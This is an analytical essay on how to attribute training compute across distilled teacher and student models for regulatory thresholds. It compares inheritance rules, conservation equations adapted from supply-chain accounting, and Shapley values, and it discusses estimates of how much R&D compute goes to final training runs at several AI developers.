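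Adding a teacher's total compute to the student's own can also count the same compute twice within one model. Casper and colleagues say that DeepSeek distilled R1 into V3, and the released version of R1 was built on V3's base model, which took about 3.3e24 FLOP to train. If the version distilled into V3 had the same base, adding R1's total to V3's own training compute would give at least 6.6e24 FLOP, with the base counted twice. A count that assigns a student all of its teachers' compute should therefore include each distinct piece of compute once, rather than add up the teachers' totals.

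Under the Commission's rules, if Y starts from X's weights and Z from Y's, the compute behind the earlier weights counts, and the totals for X, Y and Z are 1, 2 and 3. If each model instead trains from scratch on its teacher's private text, the teacher's training is exempt and each total is 1. The exemption appears to cover the text that trained the teacher too, so the compute used to generate X's text would count toward Y's total but not Z's.

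To conserve the total, a teacher has to give up whatever compute it passes to its students. Lenzen and colleagues describe a system of linear equations that does this for supply chains. Adapted to distillation, it uses these quantities:

- *sᵢ* is the new compute used for model *i*.
- *hᵢ* is the compute assigned to model *i* before it passes any on.
- *wᵢⱼ* is the fraction of *hᵢ* that passes from model *i* to its student *j*.
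- *cᵢ* is the fraction of *hᵢ* that stays in model *i*'s reported figure.

For each model *j*, the amount before passing any on is its own new compute plus what it receives from its teachers:

*hⱼ* = *sⱼ* + Σᵢ *wᵢⱼhᵢ*

Each model *i* then reports *cᵢhᵢ*. The reported figures add up to the compute used, whatever that amount is for each model, if and only if every model satisfies:

*cᵢ* + Σⱼ *wᵢⱼ* = 1

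The fractions of its compute that a model keeps and passes on must add up to 1, so a model without students keeps everything. Adding the first equation over all models shows that the total of the *h* values equals the new compute plus everything passed on. Under the condition, the reported figures add up to the total of the *h* values minus everything passed on, which is the new compute. Full inheritance breaks the condition because X keeps all of its unit and also passes all of it to Y, so its fractions add up to 2.

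| Rule | X | Y | Z | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own compute only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Full inheritance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Keep half, pass on half | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 3 |
| Pass on everything | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Shapley value | 0.33 | 0.83 | 1.83 | 3 |

In the third row, X keeps half of its unit and passes on the other half. Y then has 1.5 units and keeps 0.75, and Z keeps everything it has. The Shapley value divides X's unit among all three models and Y's unit between Y and Z. Both methods require restating Y's figure once Z is added, because Y was previously the last model in the chain and its figure was 1.5 under either rule.

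Shares can add up to the original compute and still not be sensible. Suppose training a teacher took 10 units of compute and training its student took 1, and a rule moves half of each model's figure to the model it teaches. The teacher's figure is then 5 and the student's is 6. If the developer inserts a tiny intermediate model that learns from the teacher and writes the student's training text, using almost no compute, the rule moves 5 units to the intermediate model and 2.5 of those to the student, whose figure falls to 3.5. A second intermediate model would lower it to 2.25. The total is 11 in all three cases.

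Lenzen and colleagues found the same problem in their supply chain. Under a fixed 50% rule, adding a retailer that only resold the food cut the consumer's share from 0.7 to 0.35 hectares. Another method they criticise scales the cumulative figures down until they add up to the original total. For X, Y and Z, it would turn 1, 2 and 3 into 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Adding an intermediate model that took no compute after Z would make the cumulative figures 1, 2, 3 and 3, and scaling them would cut Z's figure from 1.5 to 1.

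They solve this by having each company keep a fraction equal to its value added divided by its net output. The sand mine keeps 50% and the food company 64%. A retailer that adds no value keeps nothing and leaves the consumer's share unchanged.

Compute can't replace value added in this formula. If each model kept a fraction equal to its own new compute divided by the total assigned to it, it would keep exactly the compute it used, so X would keep its whole unit and nothing would pass to Y. The formula needs some other measure of what each model contributed, such as its market value or the improvement in ability. Market values are often unavailable for internal models, and Erben and colleagues' objections to measuring ability apply here too.

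A simpler safeguard is to require unreleased models to pass on everything. The student's figure would then return to 6, no matter how many internal models came between it and the teacher. But a developer could still release an intermediate model just to lower the student's figure, so this rule would need the same check for throwaway models as splitting by tokens does.

### Which total should the shares add up to?

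A conserving rule guarantees only that the shares add up to the amount someone chose to divide. If that amount is the compute used to generate a dataset, the students' shares can add up exactly and still leave out most of the compute their developer used.

Denain and Wu estimated how much of the spending on R&D compute goes to the final training of released models. They combined Epoch AI's earlier estimate for OpenAI with the stock market filings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

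| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million |

The remainder includes synthetic data generation, experiments at various scales and models that the companies never released. A rule that divided generation compute among students would account for part of it, but Denain and Wu don't estimate how much. Experiments are often a shared resource too, because they help several later models. They are even harder to divide than a dataset, since a dataset's developer can record which students trained on it, but no similar record shows how much a failed experiment contributed to each later model.

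The percentages are rough estimates of shares of spending. Denain and Wu expect experiments to use chips less efficiently than final training runs, because of failed jobs and waiting time. If so, final training runs account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending. MiniMax's percentage also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which they estimate cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's percentage falls to 12.2%, which they treat as a lower bound because the calculation still includes the research spending on those models.

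A company could make its models' figures add up to all of its R&D compute by increasing each in proportion. Suppose the percentages applied to FLOP as well as dollars, and a model used 2e24 FLOP in final training. OpenAI's ratio would raise the model's figure to 2.1e25, above the EU's threshold, and MiniMax's would raise it to 8.8e24, below it. If the video model Hailuo were excluded, MiniMax's ratio would raise the figure to 1.6e25, which is above the threshold. So whether a language model crosses the threshold could depend on an uncertain estimate for an unrelated video model.

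The Commission avoids this by excluding compute that improves a model only through what people learn from it, such as compute used for exploratory research. Casper and colleagues would count the developer's own experiments, though they accept that the boundary between basic research and work on a particular model will sometimes be unclear.

Even a company's whole budget can leave out work its models depend on. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the leaders can spend less on experiments because they learn from publications, rumours and the outputs of leading models. MiniMax's higher share for final training fits this explanation, but Z.ai's share doesn't. Experimental results, like data, are non-rival, so another company can use them without appearing in the accounts of the company that paid for the experiment.
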